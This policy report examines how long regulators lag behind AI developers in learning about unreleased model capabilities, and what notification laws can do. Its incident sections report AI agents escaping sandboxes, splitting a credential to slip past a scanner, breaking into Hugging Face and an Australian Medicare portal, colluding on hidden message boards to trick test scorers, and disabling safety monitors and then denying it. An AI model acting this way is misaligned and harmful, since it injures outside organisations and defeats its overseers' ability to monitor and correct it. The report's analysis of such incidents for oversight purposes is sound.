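# Unreleased AI capabilities: how far regulators lag behind developers, and what notification rules can do

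## From training run to release: what developers see first

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they commonly work with a new model for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time, staff test the model, use it in their own work and decide whether to sell it. Governments have begun to write rules about what the companies must tell them, and when. Such a rule has to specify which event in a model's development or use triggers the duty to report, and officials cannot see most of those events.

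### One model, stage by stage

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic presented on 7 April 2026, is a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's history before that date in unusual detail. A system card is a developer's report on what a model can do and how it behaved in tests.

A training run begins with pre-training. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the computation gradually adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the text better. For Mythos Preview, the material came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Engineers watch the prediction error fall and save copies of the model at intervals, known as checkpoints or snapshots. They can run and test these copies much like a finished model, so a developer can learn roughly what the model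 will be able to do before training ends. Anthropic saw early indications during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. At this point, an outsider can see little more than that a data centre exists and draws power.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. At this stage the developer can examine transcripts of training episodes and the activity inside the model as it produces an answer, which customers never see. In a small number of episodes, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model was working out how a grader would score it. Its written reasoning showed no trace of this, so someone with only the written output would have missed it.

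Developers test a model's capabilities while they are still training it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In one test on the Firefox browser, it turned four distinct bugs into working attacks, while the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, managed only one, and did so unreliably. A few outsiders also get access at this stage, by invitation. Anthropic gave the model to external groups, including government organisations. In outside testing, an early snapshot completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert more than ten hours, according to the model's system card. It failed in a second simulation, of an industrial control network. The simulated networks also lacked the defensive tools that many real companies have, so the result is weak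 evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded target.

Internal deployment means making a model available for real work only inside the company that built it; statutes call this "internal use". For Mythos Preview it began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage its infrastructure, so it first held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had never done before a widespread internal rollout. Over six weeks of use, the company found problems that its tests had missed. Staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, which the public learned about in April. In these incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model, it took reckless shortcuts to finish a task, such as pulling credentials out of a computer's memory. Anthropic concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it first used those versions internally. Its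 automated audits could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred.

External release means giving anyone outside the company access to a model for their own use, whether a few partners or the public. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a few partners that maintain important software infrastructure, on terms that limit them to cybersecurity work. Its own safety policy did not require it to keep the model off general sale. The partners could then judge the model for themselves, while everyone else had to rely on a document about it.

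Anthropic released a later model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is publicly available for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it. Even after a public release, then, researchers who test Fable 5 may learn little about how good the underlying model is at breaking into computers.

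### What stays out of sight

A rule that applies only after release will not cover models in training, models used only inside the company, or unpublished research results. OpenAI chose to disclose examples of all three in the summer of 2026, which is how they became public.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. Few people outside OpenAI could have found this out for themselves.

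A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described a model in internal use that could work on its own for very long periods. Employees used it under monitoring and saw it get around restrictions in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored access. The public learned of the pause several weeks later.

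The same model had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how often one distance can recur among points in a plane. OpenAI announced the disproof about two months before the July post but did not release the model. Until that announcement, the disproof was an unpublished research result that gave evidence of what the company's best system could do. Research results in this sense also include training methods that make the next model cheaper and tests that went badly. A company can disclose a result and release a model separately. It can publish a theorem but withhold the system that found it, or sell a model without disclosing how it was trained.

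Employees often use a different version of a model from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the usual differences. A released model has been trained to refuse harmful requests and comes with content filters and usage restrictions. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because safeguards can reduce performance and the users are colleagues, not anonymous strangers. An internal model also has wider permissions, including access to the developer's own servers that a customer's chatbot lacks. It may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and some employees can rewrite its standing instructions.

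There is little public evidence of how common this is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) described much the same differences but called its account speculative, because companies had published almost nothing about their internal practice. Anthropic has since reported that its staff came to use Mythos Preview with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models, precisely because it seemed so reliable. But this is one company's report on one model, and a company that runs its internal models more loosely has less reason to publish the fact.

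### Why the law begins at the market

Releasing a model produces information that the developer does not control. Users report faults, researchers publish analyses, journalists write about what they find, and rivals examine the product. A regulator who reads the newspapers will learn something about a released model even if its developer files nothing. According to Kwon and Casper, internal use generates no such signals, and information comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it.

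In one unusual case, OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour during an internal evaluation finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet), then posted a new training technique to a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but several participants in an open contest for training small models had already built the technique into their entries. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the source. A leak like this is no basis for oversight, because it gave the contestants a useful technique but the explanation of how it had reached them came from OpenAI.

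Legislators have nonetheless attached most duties to release. This makes sense for ordinary goods because the main danger is to the customer. A carmaker crash-tests a new model before selling it, and a toymaker checks for parts a child could choke on. Kwon and Casper argue that frontier AI rules took over this kind of product regulation's assumptions that development is finished before deployment starts and that harm comes from use outside the company, so duties can begin at market entry. Market entry is also a practical trigger because it happens on a particular day and the regulator can observe it.

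Mythos Preview does not fit those assumptions. Development and deployment overlapped: Anthropic's employees were already relying on early versions while training continued, and the company changed the training in response to problems that arose in their work. Those problems also began inside Anthropic, before its cybersecurity partners had the model.

Under the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, the detailed report on a model's capabilities and risks is due when the developer places the model on the market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public reports they require are not due until then, although each law adds separate duties for internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed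 more than 20 enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the EU and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Until a regulator or a court adopts that reading, however, it is a weak basis for imposing duties on internal use.

Regulation can start earlier, as it does in other industries. Drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, long before the drug goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities.

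The case for treating AI in a similar way reached a wider policy audience in January 2025, when METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argued that testing just before release suits products that endanger their buyers, but that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, through theft, misuse by staff or actions that nobody intended. It wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to be more open about unreleased models. It did not ask them to publish everything, and it acknowledged that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

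A report by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, followed in April. It recommended that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share the critical information with selected government agencies. It also gave a commercial reason to expect the problem to grow. A company whose model can do the work of its own researchers may earn more by keeping the model than by selling it, and competitors would then have no chance to study it. The report acknowledged that the evidence for such a shift was thin. It consisted of a few cases such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it. By the end of the year, California and New York had both enacted laws with provisions on internal use.

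### Telling, inspecting and permitting

Notification is one kind of rule for unreleased models. It requires a developer to tell an authority that something exists or has happened, but lets the developer keep working without waiting for consent. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers send a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which prepares for and responds to disasters.

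Access means an authority or outside evaluator can directly test the model or inspect the records. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, does this by agreement with developers. In May 2026, CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are much closer than any public product to what the company's own staff see.

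Under an approval rule, a developer may not proceed until an authority consents. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators introduced in September 2025, comes close to this. It would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced model without complying with a government evaluation programme, and would have officials verify conformity before release. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so, as Kwon and Casper point out, the ban would not cover a model kept in-house. The bill would also let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but Kwon and Casper note that officials can demand material about a model only if they already know that somebody has it. A notice can tell them, so notification is useful even where an authority has strong powers of access.

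The other authorities differ a good deal in what they can compel. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They file it with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models by agreement with their developers. Microsoft announced such an agreement in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

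CAISI has had the most unsettled history. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from May 2026, listed all five major American developers as participants, but the arrangement was voluntary and the centre had no permanent legal standing. By October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The article relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's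 budget.

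## How long regulators wait, and how to measure it

The case for notification rests partly on the claim that officials learn what frontier models can do weeks or months after developers do. Nobody appears to publish an ongoing measure of this delay. The evidence comes from a handful of cases in which a company, a newspaper or a parliament has published enough dates to calculate it.

### Five dates

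Published estimates usually give the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Those dates are the easiest to find, but they leave the government out altogether. A fuller record, for a model or for an incident, needs five dates:

1. the developer learns of the capability;
2. internal deployment begins;
3. an authority learns of the capability;
4. the public learns of it;
5. an authority can act on what it knows.

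The events can come in a different order, and some may never happen.

The disclosure lag is the time between a developer learning of a capability and the authority learning of it. A notification rule can shorten this lag, so it is the measure to use when judging such a rule. The public's lag starts at the same point and ends when the public finds out. It matters most to people who rely on published information, such as academic researchers or a hospital's security staff.

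For accidents and misuse inside the company, it makes more sense to count from internal deployment, because from then on the model is working on real systems and no official can object. Exposure to theft starts earlier, during training, because a thief can use a checkpoint that no employee has yet put to work. A cyber defence agency will want to know how long it has between learning of a capability and attackers getting it. The time between an authority learning of a capability and being able to act shows whether the notice was useful. Notification alone does little to shorten that last delay, which usually comes from a lack of powers, staff or access to the model.

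The dates listed here are less certain than they look, because a developer learns different things about a model at different times. Anthropic saw signs of Claude Mythos Preview's general strength during training, but found out about its reckless shortcuts only when staff began using it. Outside testers supplied the results on simulated networks, and those results are a lower bound, since the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in an attempt. Anthropic also reports that, late in its evaluations, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. The date a developer learned of a capability therefore has to be established separately for each one, and an outsider can usually show only that the developer knew by a certain day.

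*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects to Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment, which covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. It prefers to call those "unreleased models", and argues that the permissions and controls on a model in internal use matter whether or not the model is also on sale. The choice of definition affects how the lag is measured. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it and the lag on its capabilities more or less ends, but they may still not know what the company's staff let their own version do, and that lag can last for years.

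### Claude Mythos Preview

The first firm date for Mythos Preview is 24 February 2026, when internal use began. In its risk report from the same month, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.6 as the most capable model to discuss.

The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, 30 days after internal use began, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of it, including a draft blog post, in a data store that anyone could search. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with "early access customers" and called it "a step change" in performance. It gave a detailed account when it announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

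It is harder to say when officials learned. *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) quotes an Anthropic official as saying that the company had briefed senior people across the US government "prior to any external release". The discussions covered both attack and defence, and included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks. The official gave no date, and "external release" could mean either the April launch or the point when early-access customers got the model, which was no later than 26 March.

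Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Some officials therefore knew about the model by day 33 at the latest. On 10 April, Fortune (2026) credited Axios with the news that Anthropic had given its warnings at least a month earlier, which would move the date to about 10 March, or day 14. The only evidence for a date before 29 March is this second-hand remark and the company's own undated statement. Some officials may well have first heard of the model from the leak.

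Even well-documented dates change as people repeat them. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, dated the release to partners 14 April, a week after the date on Anthropic's system card. A regulator who wants to measure lags should collect dates from original documents, preferably as events happen.

CISA had heard about the model but still had no access to it two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although some other government bodies were already using it. A week before that report, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the government had spent the past year cutting CISA's resources and was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW explained that Anthropic had refused to relax limits on military uses of its models, and that the White House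 had ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's tools.

Anthropic then briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, and members of a House committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Defense One (2026) did not report on CISA's access until June. Its article also mentioned earlier complaints from federal technology leaders that the White House's cyber office had not told them enough about how to use the model to scan for flaws. Different parts of the government therefore learned of Mythos Preview at different times over two months or more, and CISA, which perhaps had the most obvious need for the model, was among the last to get it.

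European officials waited longer. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that they had four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic was about to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the start of June. A month later, the European Commission confirmed that the invitation had not led to access, following a US government export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The confirmation came 127 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

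A Commission spokesman had said that the EU would ensure access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission thus knew about the model no later than April but could not insist on seeing it until August, and earlier notice would have lengthened that wait.

### OpenAI's long-running model, and GPT-4

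OpenAI announced what its long-running model could do in mathematics sooner than it disclosed how the model behaved. The public learned of the Erdős disproof in May 2026, but did not learn of the sandbox escape and the post on GitHub, the public code repository, until 20 July.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* estimated that at least ten weeks passed between the GitHub post and its disclosure, which would date the post to 11 May at the latest. OpenAI quickly closed the post, so it knew of it almost at once. If the estimate is right, the escape probably came before the mathematical announcement, which, as Transformer noted, did not mention misbehaviour. OpenAI's July post does not date the incident or mention telling any government.

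In those ten weeks, OpenAI found other worrying episodes. In one, after a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran. During the pause in internal access, the company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and replayed some of the earlier incidents to see whether its new monitor would catch them. After the pause, it ran the model for several more weeks before publishing anything. An official who learned of this on 20 July could comment on the decision to bring the model back but could no longer influence it.

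GPT-4 is the usual historical comparison. OpenAI released it in March 2023, so the six months of work before release began in about September 2022. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats those months as internal use. The US government did not yet have an AI testing body, and when any official learned of the model is not well established. Only the public's lag can therefore be estimated, to the nearest month or so.

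### When the developer is late too

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took weeks to find out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

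The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and had been assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in America), it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare statistics service, where it retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

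Staff at Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily review of the inbox, and started checking the claim the following Monday. The agency reported the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service, on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

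Albanese counted three months, which roughly matches the 83 days from the break-in to the email. The disclosure lag is 29 days if counted from OpenAI's record of 12 August, and perhaps longer if the security team knew about the incident before recording it. OpenAI took the other 54 days to discover what its own agent had done. A reporting deadline that runs from when the developer learns of an event does not shorten that delay. It may even do some harm, because a company that reviews its records less often will learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

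The table sets out the dates for all four cases. Where the record gives only a limit, the entry says so.

| | Developer learns | Internal use begins | An authority learns | The public learns | An authority can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By about September 2022 | About the same time | No clear date | March 2023 | No US testing body yet |
| Mythos Preview | In training, before 24 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | By 29 March (US) | 26 March (leak), 7 April (full account) | June (CISA's access), August (EU's powers) |
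| OpenAI's long-running model (sandbox escape) | By about 11 May 2026 | Before the escape | No date published | 20 July 2026 | No date published |
| Medicare breach | By 12 August 2026 | By 19 June 2026 | 10 September (email), 11 September (read) | 23 September 2026 | 14 September (checks begin) |

### What a lag costs in capability

A wait of ten weeks matters because AI systems improve quickly. There are two rough ways to estimate how much their capabilities improve during a given wait.

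One way to measure the lag uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic recently estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every four months, or 122 days. Over a lag of t days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power t/D, where D is the doubling time in days. For a 70-day lag the factor is about 1.5, so the best models go from ten-hour tasks to fifteen-hour tasks while officials wait.

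The other uses the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a 70-day lag equals about 3 points and a 180-day lag about 7. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 7 or 8 points higher than its o1, from December 2024.

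| Interval | Days | Time horizon multiplies by | Index rises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare: OpenAI's record to its email | 29 | 1.2 | 1 point |
| Mythos Preview: internal use to announcement | 42 | 1.3 | 2 points |
| Long-running model: GitHub post to disclosure | 70 | 1.5 | 3 points |
| Mythos Preview: internal use to 1 July, EU still without access | 127 | 2.1 | 5 points |
| A lag as long as GPT-4's, at today's pace | 180 | 2.8 | 7 points |

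These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Over a 180-day lag, time horizons grow by a factor of 4.1 at the faster pace and 1.8 at the slower. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by the spring of 2026, so anyone who applies the trend to a newer model extrapolates beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so a model twice as good would get the same score.

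A more basic difficulty is that the trends describe a smooth average across the industry, while an official faces one model at a time, and models arrive in steps. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above its own earlier trend. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a description, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. An official who knew only about Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was behind by that whole step, and by a much larger one in writing working attacks on a browser. The factor of 1.3 in the table does not reflect these steps. The conversion is useful for comparing reporting deadlines, say 30 days with 90, but it is a poor guide to how far behind an authority was in any particular case, and it does not show whether the capability the authority didn't know about was dangerous.

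### The models that never enter the count

Averaging the known lags introduces a selection problem, because a lag enters the data only when it ends. If a company has been using a model internally for eight months and has told nobody, that lag is missing because it is long. Some models will never appear in the data. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a model internally for the model's whole life without releasing it to the public.

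An average based only on released models can be far too low. Suppose that developers start using ten models internally on 1 January, then release five after two months and the other five after a year. A researcher who looks at the released models at the end of June will report an average delay of two months, but the true average is seven.

Statisticians meet the same problem in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. They keep those patients in the calculation as having survived "at least" so many months. With the same method, the researcher in the example could report that half of the models were still unreleased after six months. But the method needs a list of every case that has started, which doctors have for a medical trial but only developers have for AI models. The record is poor even for released models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* says only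 that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear to have been used internally" before release. Requiring developers to report the start of internal use would supply the list.

The known cases could also overstate the usual wait. Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview in such detail because the model alarmed the company, and the Medicare dates are public because an agent broke into a government system. Routine models may reach the public faster, without anyone recording the dates. We can't tell from four cases which error is larger, and their average would mean very little.

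### Whether the wait is getting longer

Delaney and colleagues come closest to publishing an estimate of the trend. They write that the period of purely internal use has shortened from about six months for GPT-4 to cases like GPT-5, which had three weeks of safety testing by contractors. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the three weeks cover only the time that METR, an outside tester, had access to GPT-5 before release, and OpenAI may have been testing it internally for longer. The comparison is weak because the six months for GPT-4 cover OpenAI's whole preparation for release. Their figure for Mythos Preview, at least six weeks, falls between the two.

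Even so, developers are likely to hurry, because a company that has spent heavily on a model wants to earn the money back before a rival releases something better. Researchers questioned for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned this commercial pressure, along with leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

More of them, however, expected secrecy, at least for models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep such models internal and a fifth thought companies would deploy them publicly. These are predictions from a small group, so they carry limited weight. One participant described a practice that would make the usual measurement misleading. A company trains a large model, keeps it, and sells cheaper models distilled from it, which means they are trained to imitate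 its output. The lags would look short because the products would come out promptly, even though the company never released its strongest model.

Events in 2026 suggest longer waits for the most capable models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations in June, but it did not offer the model for general sale. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Stix and colleagues, and later Delaney and colleagues, think companies may also withhold models that speed up AI research.

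A longer wait for release does not necessarily mean a longer disclosure lag, because companies can disclose a capability before the public can use it. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale, the first time it had done so, and OpenAI announced its concern about the cyber capabilities of Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, before releasing that model. Release dates are most of the data researchers have, and they cannot tell from these dates whether officials are waiting longer than they used to. They would need a record of the day an authority learned of each model or incident. Of these four cases, only the Medicare breach has such a record, and the emails that establish it are public because an Australian senator asked for them.

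## Whether to require notice at all

A long disclosure lag is not in itself a reason for a law. Companies in every industry know things about their products that no government has asked to hear. The argument for making AI developers notify an authority needs four premises:

1. A model can do serious harm before its external release.
2. Authorities have no other reliable way to learn about such a model.
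3. Authorities would act differently if they knew earlier.
4. The gain would exceed the cost of the notices.

A critic needs to refute only one of these premises. Critics differ on which one they dispute, and some of the best evidence for one premise counts against another.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

Theft is the simplest route. Whoever copies a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring that the developer adds for customers, and Transformer is critical of the companies' security. Employees are another danger, since some work with "helpful-only" versions that refuse nothing. Transformer gives the hypothetical example of a malicious insider who gets a model to send its own weights to a foreign government. The 2026 incidents described below involved neither thieves nor malicious staff, so concern about theft and insiders still depends on what such people could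 plausibly do.

A model can also help developers build its successors faster. According to Transformer, OpenAI recently disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A model that does this work could undermine it by hiding an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards a dead end. Staff would struggle to notice, because nobody knows the right answer to a research question in advance. Stix and colleagues worry that a model with hidden aims could gain resources and influence through its research work, and that a company with automated research could become powerful enough to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. There is little direct evidence for either outcome, but the concern has entered policy debate in Washington. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta,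 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to make companies disclose AI's part in developing new models.

The remaining route is loss of control, in which a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. There is now more evidence for this route than for the others, most of it from the summer of 2026.

### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached it anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the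 intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone were sharing an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible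 tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

The investigators looked at little outside the week of 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators said they had flagged any important cuts. Within those limits, they found that an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack, so a notification duty that begins at release would never have applied to that model. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

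OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems, with three organisations affected in total. The prompts had described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that helped run the tests. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third case, the model stopped when it identified its target as real.

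In a follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which its first review had missed. It also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

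### How much the breaches prove

Both companies were testing hacking ability with the usual safeguards off, so the July cases show that testing can itself hurt outsiders, but not that a model doing ordinary office work will attack anyone. Later evidence comes closer to showing that. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that two OpenAI agents switched off or weakened monitoring tools during internal coding jobs in early October, and that one of them then denied it. CNA mentions no outside victim in either case. One of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing a month earlier, so the incident is better evidence about internal use than about the period before release.

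People disagree about how serious these incidents are. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), observed that the incidents disclosed so far had caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. Both are right. The first premise holds if "serious" means that a model can break into several companies without being told to, but if it means a catastrophe, the July cases are only an early sign of it.

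A sceptic can also object that nearly all runs are harmless, and the strongest evidence for this comes from Anthropic. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

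However, the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. Among the 141,006 runs in the first review, in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet during a cyber test, the rate was about one in 23,500. Relying on an average also means assuming that one run has no effect on the next. At Hugging Face, the agents recruited one another. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon took part. The objection is a good reason not to require a notice for every run, but it is a weak argument against requiring one for each new model, since a developer that runs a model hundreds of millions of times can expect to see some very rare behaviour.

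### What authorities can find out without a duty

The best argument for leaving disclosure to the companies is that they have disclosed a lot. Anthropic's two reachable victims had not noticed the intrusions, so the company could probably have kept quiet. But after finding all three cases by 24 July, it told the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. OpenAI has become quicker too. It disclosed the October monitoring incidents 17 and 14 days after they happened, compared with ten weeks or more for the spring's GitHub post. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published those six in September under its own new disclosure framework. President Trump, on the advice of executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, has urged the industry to police itself, and he could cite this record.

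OpenAI was less forthcoming about a German wiki that its agents had used for roughly two months as a message board for tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It said the episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. If there is no standard, a legal definition of a reportable incident would help the company as well as the public.

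After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The European Commission, which can rely on a reporting duty in the AI Act, received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before Reuters published its story, the legal duty may have produced a disclosure that the congressional letter could not, but a later report may have been a response to the press coverage.

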